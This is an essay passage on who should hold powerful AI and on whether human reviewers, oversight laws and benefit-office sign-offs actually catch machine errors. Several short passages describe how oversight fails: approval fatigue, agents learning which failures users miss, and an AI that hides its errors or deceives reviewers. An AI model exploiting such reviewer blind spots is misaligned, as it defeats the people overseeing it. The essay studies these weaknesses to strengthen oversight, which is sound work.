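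Buterin doesn't think decentralisation works without such defences. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes permanent control.

### The case against

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments couldn't have kept the method secret or removed the materials, and people in several hundred cities might have used such bombs. Real bombs need plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but Bostrom regards that as luck.

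His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from committing terrible crimes, no authority can reliably solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. Some, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. He counts civilisation as devastated if at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or if global GDP falls by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

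Better education or mental health care might shrink the apocalyptic residual, but Bostrom expects that halving it would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. We don't know how destructive a new weapon will be, so one attacker might be enough to devastate civilisation, or it might take thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10,000 on a scale of powers of ten, halving the number of attackers has only about a 7.5 per cent chance of bringing it below the number needed.

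Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing could protect against a weapon as easy to make as his imagined bomb. He describes a tag with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear around the neck. At $140 per person per year, it would cost less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He acknowledges that such a system could protect despots from rebellion. Giving everyone a dangerous technology could therefore lead to the concentrated power that wide distribution was supposed to prevent.

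Wei Dai also opposes spreading AI power. When a commenter on his 2025 list of dangers proposed it, he replied that it would worsen almost all of them, and that he wasn't sure which it would improve. He thinks the average person is less likely than the head of an AI laboratory to worry about whether human values are sound. The commenter argued that companies nearly always choose profit, while individuals sometimes choose what is right. Dai answered that many small holders of AI would still have to compete in markets, so the pressure to put profit first would remain. He isn't sure whether concentrated power is good or bad in itself, and would rather use regulation and international agreements to override the market.

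The commenter replied that competition would be milder if nobody could win enormous power. That is plausible for competition between laboratories, but it doesn't help with manipulation. A thousand small companies that each depend on pleasing their users might offer even more flattering assistants than three large ones.

### Ten thousand holders or ten

Suppose 10,000 people have an AI that could help them cause a catastrophe, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that none of them does is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63 per cent. If only 10 people have the AI, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of trying to seize power, the chance of at least one attempt is about 10 per cent. The table treats every attempt as a success unless other people stop it.

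| Chance of at least one disaster | 10,000 holders | 10 holders |
|---|---|---|
| In one year | 63% | 10% |
| In ten years | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| In one year, if others stop nine attempts in ten | 10% | 1% |
| In one year, if each holder is ten times as likely to try | Over 99.9% | 65% |

The restricted arrangement looks much safer in any one year, but its chance of disaster reaches the same 63 per cent within ten years. The figures are invented, and they leave out how bad each disaster would be. On average, 10,000 holders produce one catastrophe a year and 10 holders produce one seizure every ten years, so restriction is worse if a seizure does more than ten times as much harm as a catastrophe. Someone who expects a typical catastrophe to kill a million people, and a seizure to put a tyrant in charge for ever, may well prefer 10,000 holders. *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant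 weapons?* argues that a seizure might be less harmful, because superintelligence would make it very cheap to give everyone an extraordinarily good life and most humans are at least slightly altruistic. This offers little reassurance if the person who seizes power is not altruistic.

Defence by other people could change the comparison. If they stop nine catastrophic attempts in ten, 10,000 people with these tools are no more dangerous than 10 whom nobody can stop. The 10 may also be harder to stop, because few people outside the group would have an AI that could match theirs.

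The calculation also assumes that holders act independently. If all 10,000 relied on the same AI, and a hidden fault could make either all or none of them cause a catastrophe, the yearly chance would be only 1 in 10,000, but all 10,000 catastrophes would happen at once. Holders may also copy one another, and Bostrom expects a first attack to give other people the idea. In a small group, holders may act out of fear of each other. Bostrom describes a world in which only a few states have a terrible weapon but whoever strikes first is safe, so even fairly peaceful governments have a reason to strike. If similar fear made each of the 10 holders ten times as likely to try to seize power, the yearly risk would be 65 per cent.

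### Equal tools and unequal means

Barak compares today's AI with the mainframe computers of the 1960s, which gave way to small machines that people could own. But he concedes that AI is moving in the opposite direction, because more intelligence takes more computing power, data and electricity. Even if everyone had the same model, some people could run far more of it.

Suppose a quarry company wants to dig beside a village, and each side's chance of winning the planning dispute equals its share of all the hours spent on the case. The company's staff spend 4,000 hours and 200 villagers spend 10 hours each, so the villagers have a 33 per cent chance. Then both sides get the same AI, which works as well as a person. The villagers can afford 2,000 hours of it, and the company buys a million. The villagers' chance falls to about 0.4 per cent, because the AI lets the company buy far more labour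 than they can.

The result is very different if extra work stops helping at some point. A planning inspector can read only so much. If work beyond 10,000 hours per side makes no difference, the villagers have a 29 per cent chance, nearly as good as before. Equal tools should therefore help poorer people most with jobs that need only a limited amount of work, such as making a will. They help less in contests where more effort always gives an advantage, as it may in share trading or political advertising.

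The company's AI may also be able to learn what persuades inspectors from records of 300 earlier applications, which the villagers' AI doesn't have. Buterin has since proposed "adversarial interoperability" as a way to weaken monopolies, according to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes ‘Adversarial Interoperability’ Strategy to Combat Monopolies*. The term usually means building products that work with a dominant company's service without its permission. That could help users get their own data out of a large platform, but it wouldn't give them the money to run a million hours of AI.

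### Losing influence without a coup

People might lose their influence even if nobody seized power and every AI did what its owner asked. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. About 60 per cent of GDP in the United States pays for labour. If AI does that work, most people lose their wages, and with them much of their influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, as in some states funded by oil. Companies and countries that keep relying on humans may fall behind those that don't.

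The state could tax the AI companies and give everyone an income. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

A personal AI wouldn't make employers need its owner, because they could run the same AI without her. It might help her defend her interests, though. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that good advice from AIs loyal to ordinary people is the biggest reason for hope. But he worries that people can all see a bad outcome coming and still fail to coordinate to prevent it. For example, someone who makes long educational videos will lose viewers to rivals who make clickbait, even if all of them have loyal AIs. He also doubts that governments would let people have AIs that could organise an effective protest. He thinks governments may have AIs that do whatever they say, while everyone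 else gets "hobbled civilian versions".

Pensioners are evidence against the strongest version of this argument, since democracies often treat them well without needing their labour. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it stayed one. Both examples suggest that political rights can survive if people have them before their work loses its value. But Norway still needs soldiers, nurses and police officers, and pensioners vote alongside workers who expect to retire one day. There is no example yet of a country that needs hardly anyone's work.

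Augmentation could slow this process, but only for as long as a person with AI does better work than AI alone.

### Between secrecy and general release

A delay before general release helps only if someone uses the time. If 10,000 people get a dangerous AI six months later and nothing else has changed, the 63 per cent yearly risk starts six months later. Delay can be more useful when a technology still needs rare skills or equipment, because society can then screen the few people able to use it. Bostrom suggests background checks in some biology laboratories. He also suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a DNA synthesis machine. But Buterin thinks whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

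Giving defenders access first makes better use of a delay. It works best when they can share the protection without sharing the AI, as a software company does when it releases a patch. It works less well when the protection must be installed in many places, such as new ventilation in every school to reduce disease. It also strengthens the companies that get early access. A bank could use the AI to fix its security and then to overtake smaller banks, unless its licence forbids the second use and somebody checks that it complies.

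Governments could also pay for public computing, which would give universities, charities and small firms time on powerful machines. A grant of 6,000 hours would bring the villagers up to 10,000 and give them an even chance against the quarry, if hours beyond that don't help. If they do, the grant would raise the villagers' chance to only about 1 per cent. Officials might refuse computing time to people who want to challenge the government. A lottery or a fixed allowance for everyone would make this harder.

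With outside audits, a few holders keep the AI and auditors watch them closely, which is much easier with 10 holders than with 10,000. If audits cut each of 10 holders' yearly chance of trying to seize power from 1 in 100 to 1 in 500, the chance of at least one attempt in a year would fall from about 10 to 2 per cent. The auditors would need enough access to find wrongdoing and the power to stop it.

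Buterin suggests a much stronger control for emergencies. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. Any of those bodies could shut down 90 to 99 per cent of the world's available computing power, for perhaps a year or two, by withholding its signature. The signatures would cover every such chip or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army, but the control would also be useless against a single badly behaved company. His milder proposal is to make the owners of hacked equipment liable for harm that an AI does with it, which would give them a reason to secure it. He calls both ideas stopgaps that would give people time to develop better defences.

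### Evidence on attack and defence

Measurements of how much AI helps attackers can't settle whether to distribute it widely, because defenders would get it too. We need to know how many attacks succeed when both sides have the same AI.

For computer security, researchers could reuse the simulated companies from the proposed trial of advisers and agents. They would run the same contest four times, giving the AI to neither side, only the attackers, only the defenders, and both. They could repeat this with each new model. If break-ins became rarer with each generation when both sides had the AI, wide release would look much safer. If break-ins became more common, the researchers should test whether giving defenders access six months early reverses the trend. The simulated networks should include small hospitals with old software and no security staff, because attackers can choose the weakest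 target.

Ordinary infections would provide some evidence about how well defences would work against an engineered virus, which nobody can ethically release as a test. Researchers could choose at random which schools get air filters and masks, and count cases of flu. If each infected person would normally infect two others, the measures have to prevent more than half of infections to make an outbreak shrink. For a virus as contagious as measles, which can spread from one person to 15 others where nobody is immune, they would have to prevent more than 93 per cent. If filters and masks prevented only a third of infections, the case for restricting AI that can design viruses would be strong, even if wide release had made computers safer.

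## Can a human reviewer catch the machine's errors?

People who use AI can stop its mistakes only if they notice them. Defenders of augmentation assume that users will notice when they say that a person directing the work can halt it at any step.

A hospital pharmacist who checks the doses an AI proposes needs enough knowledge of the drugs to recognise a wrong dose and enough time to look at each one. She also needs a view of her own, because her agreement adds nothing if the AI's answer is her only evidence. And she needs the authority to overrule the AI without defending every delay to her manager. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar list from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues, which adds that a reviewer must be alert and want to do the job properly.

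Even experts fail if one of these is missing. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave specialists in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

### When a second opinion adds errors

Suppose an AI gets 5 per cent of drug doses wrong. A pharmacist reviewing its work corrects 40 per cent of the errors but also wrongly changes 3 per cent of the correct doses. Out of 10,000 doses, the AI gets 500 wrong. The pharmacist corrects 200 of these and misses 300, and she introduces 285 new errors among the 9,500 correct doses. Patients therefore get 585 wrong doses, 85 more than if the AI had worked alone.

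To break even, she would have to correct 285 of the 500 errors, or 57 per cent. More generally, if the AI errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer corrects a share *d* of its errors and spoils a share *f* of its correct answers, the pair's error rate is *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces errors only if *de* is larger than *f*(1 − *e*). The table keeps *f* at 3 per cent.

| AI's error rate | Share of errors the reviewer must correct to break even |
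|---|---|
| 20% | 12% |
| 10% | 27% |
| 5% | 57% |
| 3% | 97% |
| 1% | Impossible |

A reviewer who was useful with last year's AI may therefore do harm with this year's, even if she works as well as before. She may also miss a larger share of errors as they become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

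The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong. If the pharmacist phones the doctor about a suspicious dose instead of changing it, a false alarm causes only a delay. Suppose a delay does one unit of harm and a wrong dose does ten. The AI alone then does 5,000 units of harm, while the AI and pharmacist together do 3,285 (3,000 from missed errors and 285 from delays), about a third less. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, and by that standard the pharmacist is an effective reviewer.

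The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that asks permission before it deletes a database, since a needless refusal wastes only a few minutes. A human reviewer is easier to justify as a way to stop dangerous actions than as a way to get more accurate answers.

But human review has to stop errors often enough. In the ledger of invented risks, augmentation cut the risk from goals nobody chose from 10 to 3. If review were the only protection, reviewers would have to stop 70 per cent of those disasters to achieve that reduction. The pharmacist's rate of 40 per cent would lower the risk only to 6.

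### People who could see the machine's answer

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people recruited online to predict how risky it would be to release defendants before trial. Some also saw a computer program's risk score, but they still predicted less accurately than the program did alone. They couldn't judge their own accuracy or the program's, and they responded to the score differently depending on the defendant's race.

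Green and Chen followed this with *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), which added loan applications and tested several ways of presenting the score. Some of these improved people's predictions, but people could not judge accuracy well with any of them. The participants were laypeople, so experienced judges and loan officers might do better.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements, the human made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion.

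The result depended heavily on whether the people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks.

| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | Together |
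|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was right equally often on both tasks, so the break-even condition was the same and the difference in results came from the reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject better than the AI are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review works best when the AI is weaker than its reviewer, but defenders of augmentation mostly want people to use AI that is stronger than they are.

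When the AI is more accurate than people, they can improve their results by accepting everything it suggests. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that, apart from legal and ethical reasons, this makes it hard to see why a human should be involved. One safety reason to involve a human is that an AI may be right in nearly every ordinary case and disastrously wrong in a rare one. But the reviewer has to find the rare case, and most of these experiments reward people for average accuracy.

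### Twenty minutes of research

People might catch more errors if they had time to investigate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this with two-choice questions on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right. It answered three-quarters of the questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then discussed them with a chatbot and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from about 56 to 71 per cent, still below the 75 per cent they would have got by copying the AI's original answers. Some caught errors, often by questioning the chatbot until it contradicted itself. Recchia and colleagues warn that this wouldn't work against an AI that was consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

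The second study gave people much better conditions. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. They saw the AI's answer with its reasoning, then had about 20 minutes per question for online research. They got 74 per cent right, or 73 per cent if they also had a list of research questions written by the AI. Ten other people who never saw the AI's answers got 73 per cent, and two of them scored higher than all 106 freelancers.

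The research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. The likely reason is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. If an answer contains five true statements and one false one, a reader who confirms the five may conclude that the whole answer is sound. The pattern persisted in the second group of freelancers, who could earn an extra $15 for each correct answer.

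Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave call uncritical acceptance of AI answers "cognitive surrender". In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), they report three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI that the researchers had secretly set to be right or wrong. In the first experiment, access to the AI raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong. These puzzles have short answers that anyone can check with a little thought, so people missed errors they could easily have caught.

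All of this concerns honest mistakes on questions with known answers. Recchia and colleagues also used models that are now several generations old. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but that makes the reviewer's task harder, as the break-even table shows.

### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with automating a process and leaving a human to watch it and take over if something goes wrong. Because the machine does the routine work, over time the operator loses the skill and feel for the process that he would need in an emergency, and he becomes less prepared to take over as the machine improves.

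Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents in three ways. The first is approval fatigue, in which a user who is repeatedly asked for permission learns that the answer is nearly always yes and stops reading the requests. The second is loss of skill, because people who no longer do a task forget how to judge it, and beginners may never learn. The third is loss of situation awareness, meaning an up-to-date understanding of what is going on. A programmer who has only approved an agent's changes may have to start from nothing when looking for a fault, while one who wrote every line has a good idea where it might be.

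They also describe how poor review could make the AI worse. If a company trains its agent on which plans users approve, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent will learn to write plans that read smoothly. It may also learn which failures users don't notice.

Their paper is an argument with no new measurements, but there is some evidence of skill loss in medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish clinics that had introduced an AI which highlights possible growths in the bowel. In examinations done *without* the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The researchers didn't assign the AI at random, so differences between the patients may explain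 part of the fall.

Critics of this view expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to read, whereas an agent takes actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can get used to them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives the critics some support. It found that experienced users of the company's coding agent let it run without step-by-step approval about twice as often as newcomers do, but also interrupt it more often. These users may have replaced a tedious check with a better one, though the interruptions alone don't show that they stop the right actions.

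### More code than people can read

The experiments gave each reviewer a fixed set of cases, but at work AI also increases the number of cases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they take effect.

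By April 2026 the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that got any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The median reviewer approved about twice as many changes without commenting. As human review declined, the share of changes checked by AI reviewers rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

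For every 100 changes at the start, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By the end, there were 310 changes for every 100 at the start, and people reviewed about 211 of them and left 99 unreviewed. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes, but the number left unreviewed had grown roughly ninefold.

He and colleagues found no sign that the program got worse, though one would expect it to. The share of changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human reviewers may have been catching few serious errors in the first place, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead. The damage may also take longer to appear, as with code that nobody understands, which He and colleagues say their measures would miss. Human reviewers hadn't given up, since AI-written changes received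 about 9 per cent more human comments than others and took about 20 per cent longer to get through review.

Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests. This may be a sign of approval fatigue, or it may only mean that most requests are harmless. The approval rate alone doesn't show how well users catch errors. The pharmacist approves about 95 per cent of doses and catches 40 per cent of the errors. A colleague who rejected one dose in twenty at random would have the same approval rate but catch only 5 per cent of the errors.

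### Designs that help

Reviewers are usually advised to write down their own answer before they see the AI's, which may reduce overreliance but doesn't eliminate it. Participants in both of Recchia's studies did this, and most still moved towards the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion, including deciding first, with 199 participants. These reduced overreliance more than explanations of the AI's answer did, but people liked the most effective designs least, so a company that competes for users has little reason to adopt them.

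In Recchia's first study, half the participants also read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. They got 73 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. But when the AI was wrong, those who had read both sides were clearly more likely to get the right answer. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so someone should repeat it. This second result is more promising for safety, because a reviewer is needed when the AI is wrong.

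People may also do badly in experiments because they never find out when they were wrong. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled. Only 10 of the 74 studies told participants the correct answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no such feedback, human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination did 0.30 standard deviations better, though the uncertainty range includes zero.

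None of the studies assigned feedback at random, so something else may explain the difference. In one experiment, Shaw and Nave gave people feedback and paid them for correct answers, but wrong AI answers still lowered their accuracy. Feedback is also hardest to get where review matters most. A pharmacist may hear about a bad dose within hours, but a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have fled.

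People could also do part of the work instead of only approving it. Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of humans and AI did significantly better at creating things, such as text or images, than at choosing from a list. On creative tasks, the combinations averaged 0.19 above the better of the two alone, which could still be chance. Only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was just as uncertain. These results modestly favour the operator and collaborator roles on Feng and colleagues' scale over the approver. Working on the task also gives people practice, which should slow the loss of skill.

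Mitchell and colleagues recommend many other measures, including breaks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving. They also suggest grouping related actions so that a user makes one careful decision instead of forty quick ones. These are sensible, but the paper gives no figures for how many more errors reviewers would catch as a result.

### Testing a reviewer

A hospital could test whether its pharmacist catches the machine's errors by planting some, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. It would mix doses that experts know to be wrong into her normal work, and stop any she missed before they reached a patient. It would also have to check whether she changes doses that were right, because a pharmacist who rejected every dose would catch every planted error.

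If an AI gets 5 per cent of doses wrong and its reviewer spoils 3 per cent of the correct ones, she has to catch more than 57 per cent of the AI's errors to reduce the total. If she catches 29 of 50 planted errors, her score is just above that threshold, but her true rate could be between about 44 and 71 per cent. She would need to catch about 36 before the hospital could be fairly sure that she helps. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since people look harder when they expect to find something. If one dose in 200 had a planted error, a test with 50 of them would take 10,000 doses.

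The hospital should repeat the test whenever it installs a new model, and every few months to detect fatigue and lost skill. It should also compare her results with those of a second AI, which may catch more errors than she does but may share the first AI's blind spots.

Planted errors also need to resemble the ones people fear. An error that a colleague invents, such as a misplaced decimal point, may be much easier to spot than a plausible dose based on a wrong diagnosis. Researchers could have an AI choose errors that the reviewer is likely to miss, and compare the share of these she catches with the share of ordinary errors she catches. If she catches most of the ordinary errors but few of the chosen ones, she protects patients from a faulty AI but not from one that hides what it is doing.

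## What do rules requiring human oversight achieve?

Many laws require a person to review a machine's decisions, but hardly any require a test of whether that person catches its errors. A pharmacist who misses most of an AI's wrong doses still satisfies a rule that requires only a human reviewer. Such rules are the main legal guarantee that a person stays in charge. If they guarantee only that a person signs off, defenders of augmentation can't cite them as evidence that the human does any of the thinking.

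### Forty-one policies

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings from around the world and found that they take three approaches.

| What the policy requires | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by machine, or extra rights for the people affected | 20 | The GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
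| A human with discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 | Canada's directive that a person must make the final decision in high-impact federal cases |
| "Meaningful" human review | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Green argues that none of these rules reliably protects anyone. Limits on solely automated decisions make no difference in a court or child welfare office where a person already has the final say. Elsewhere, an agency can avoid the limits by hiring someone to approve whatever the computer suggests.

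Requiring human discretion helps only if people override the algorithm when it is wrong. Besides the laboratory experiments on reviewers, Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions, where judges often rejected an algorithm's advice to release a defendant and detained him. Judges were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

None of the policies that call for meaningful review defines it. Green finds that they generally expect reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and consider all other relevant information. But judges can already disagree with algorithms. Explanations can make people trust an algorithm more even when it is wrong, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.

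Green's more serious charge is that the rules are harmful as well as useless, because they make faulty systems acceptable without fixing them and shift responsibility from an agency's leaders to its front-line staff. His main example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let sentencing judges consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again. The court was worried about errors and bias, so it required a list of warnings with each score and told judges not to let the score determine the sentence. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

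Green points out that this reasoning is circular. There is no reason to use a score unless it changes some sentences, and when it does, the court's worries about errors and bias still apply.

### The word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An example is a website that automatically refuses someone credit. Organisations can still make such decisions if a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. The person can then ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

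Suppose a lender's computer refuses loans and an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal. Article 22, read literally, would not apply, because a human took part. Green quotes guidance in which European data protection authorities rejected this reading and required oversight to be more than "a token gesture".

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, closed another part of the loophole. The German company SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay loans and supplies the scores to lenders. A woman the court calls OQ was unable to get a loan after SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about her. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA gave her the score and a rough explanation of how it calculates scores. It refused to reveal the factors and their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets, and said the lenders made the actual decisions.

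A German court had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the applicant's credit score is too low. The CJEU ruled that if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, since SCHUFA would have no duty to do so and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. EU law therefore prohibits this kind of scoring unless an exception applies, even if a bank employee makes the final decision.

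The test in this ruling is how much the human actually decides. But the judges didn't specify how often a bank must depart from the scores, and any quota would be easy to abuse. Suppose a score gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 applicants, and the bank has its staff reverse 100 answers at random to show that they think for themselves. They will correct about 10 errors and introduce about 90, so the number of errors will rise from 100 to about 180. Green criticises regulators who treat frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that nobody is really reviewing it. He thinks an agency that doesn't trust an algorithm without regular overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it.

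The case also concerned a score that one company supplied to another, so it doesn't directly settle what happens when an official approves the recommendations of his own agency's computer.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

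When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The second check adds less if both people make the same mistake, as two officers may well do when looking at the same blurred photograph. Lawmakers can also waive the requirement for policing, border control, migration and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate.

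Article 14 requires companies to make oversight possible, but it sets no standard for how well overseers must perform. A company could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias without showing that reviewers catch even half of the system's errors. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research centre, complains in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people treat human oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about AI once someone is checking it.

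There is no evidence of how well Article 14 works, because its duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Omnibus, postponed them in July. The duties will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The National Law Review notes that these systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the duties will apply from 2 August 2028. The official reasons for the postponement include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to assess compliance. In late October 2026 the Commission's website still showed the July version of the Act, so these dates stood.

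Systems already in use have even longer to comply. A public authority that starts using AI to assess benefit claims in November 2027 has until 2 August 2030. If a bank starts using a credit-scoring system that month, the duties won't apply to that system unless its design changes significantly.

### Mass error in benefit offices

Government benefit systems provide better evidence of what human review does in practice. From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a computer system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It flagged mismatches between claimants' and employers' records, some of which arose only because it had spread a person's quarterly pay evenly across the whole quarter, including weeks he hadn't worked. It sent the claimant a questionnaire, often to an online account he no longer checked. If he didn't reply within 10 days, the system could find him guilty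 of fraud by default. The agency then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times that amount.

Robert Charette reported on a later state review in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018. The computer had decided about 40,200 fraud cases on its own, and 85 per cent of those findings were wrong. Agency staff had some involvement in about 22,600 others, and 44 per cent of those were wrong.

Roughly 34,000 of Michigan's false findings were made without a human and 10,000 with one. The error rate was lower when staff were involved, which suggests that they helped, but the agency didn't assign them to cases at random, so they may have had easier ones. "Some involvement" could also mean anything from an investigation to a glance. Michigan therefore shows that thousands of errors can occur even with human sign-off, but most of the false accusations were made without a human, which is evidence against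 letting a computer decide alone.

From 2013, staff at the Dutch tax authority checked childcare benefit claims by hand after a risk-scoring program selected them. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the program treated foreign nationality as a risk factor, and that staff got no explanation of why a claim had scored highly. If they found a small fault, such as a missing signature, they might demand a whole year's benefit back. The scandal affected tens of thousands of parents. A parliamentary committee called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

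Better checking of the scores wouldn't have saved most of these parents. The officials were applying a harsh interpretation of the law, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that interpretation until 2019. Some of the worst investigations began with officials' own suspicions about childminding agencies rather than a score. When the rule itself is unjust, people can review every file and still repeat the injustice thousands of times.

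Most debts under Australia's Robodebt scheme were issued without human review, so the scheme is not a clear example of human oversight failing. The government looked for overpaid benefits by taking people's yearly income from tax records and averaging it over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, and claimed benefits for the other six, would appear to have earned A$500 every fortnight and might seem to owe money. Staff had previously investigated such mismatches, but under Robodebt people had to prove that they owed nothing. In 2021 a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. Robodebt is therefore an argument for human review, or for not averaging people's income.

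### Is a weak check better than none?

The Michigan figures somewhat support the reply that even a weak check is better than none. So does an example that Green acknowledges. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff see a score that predicts whether a child will be removed from home because of abuse or neglect, and an evaluation found that they overrode many of the algorithm's errors. They also had information from the person who reported the family, which may have helped them recognise a score that made no sense.

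Green objects that the promise of human review may lead governments to adopt algorithms they should have rejected. He doesn't want to remove the reviewers and let algorithms run alone. Suppose staff working alone get 180 of 1,000 benefit claims wrong, an algorithm alone gets 300 wrong, and the algorithm with a human reviewer gets 220 wrong. If the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, requiring a reviewer prevents 80 errors. But if lawmakers allowed the algorithm only because a human would review it, the requirement leads to 40 more errors than staff made alone.

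A weak check can therefore be better than none and still leave people worse off, if it leads agencies and courts to accept algorithms they would otherwise have rejected. Green shows that they defend algorithms by pointing to human review, but he doesn't measure how often they would have rejected the algorithms without it, so his case that oversight rules do harm is weaker than his case that reviewers miss errors.

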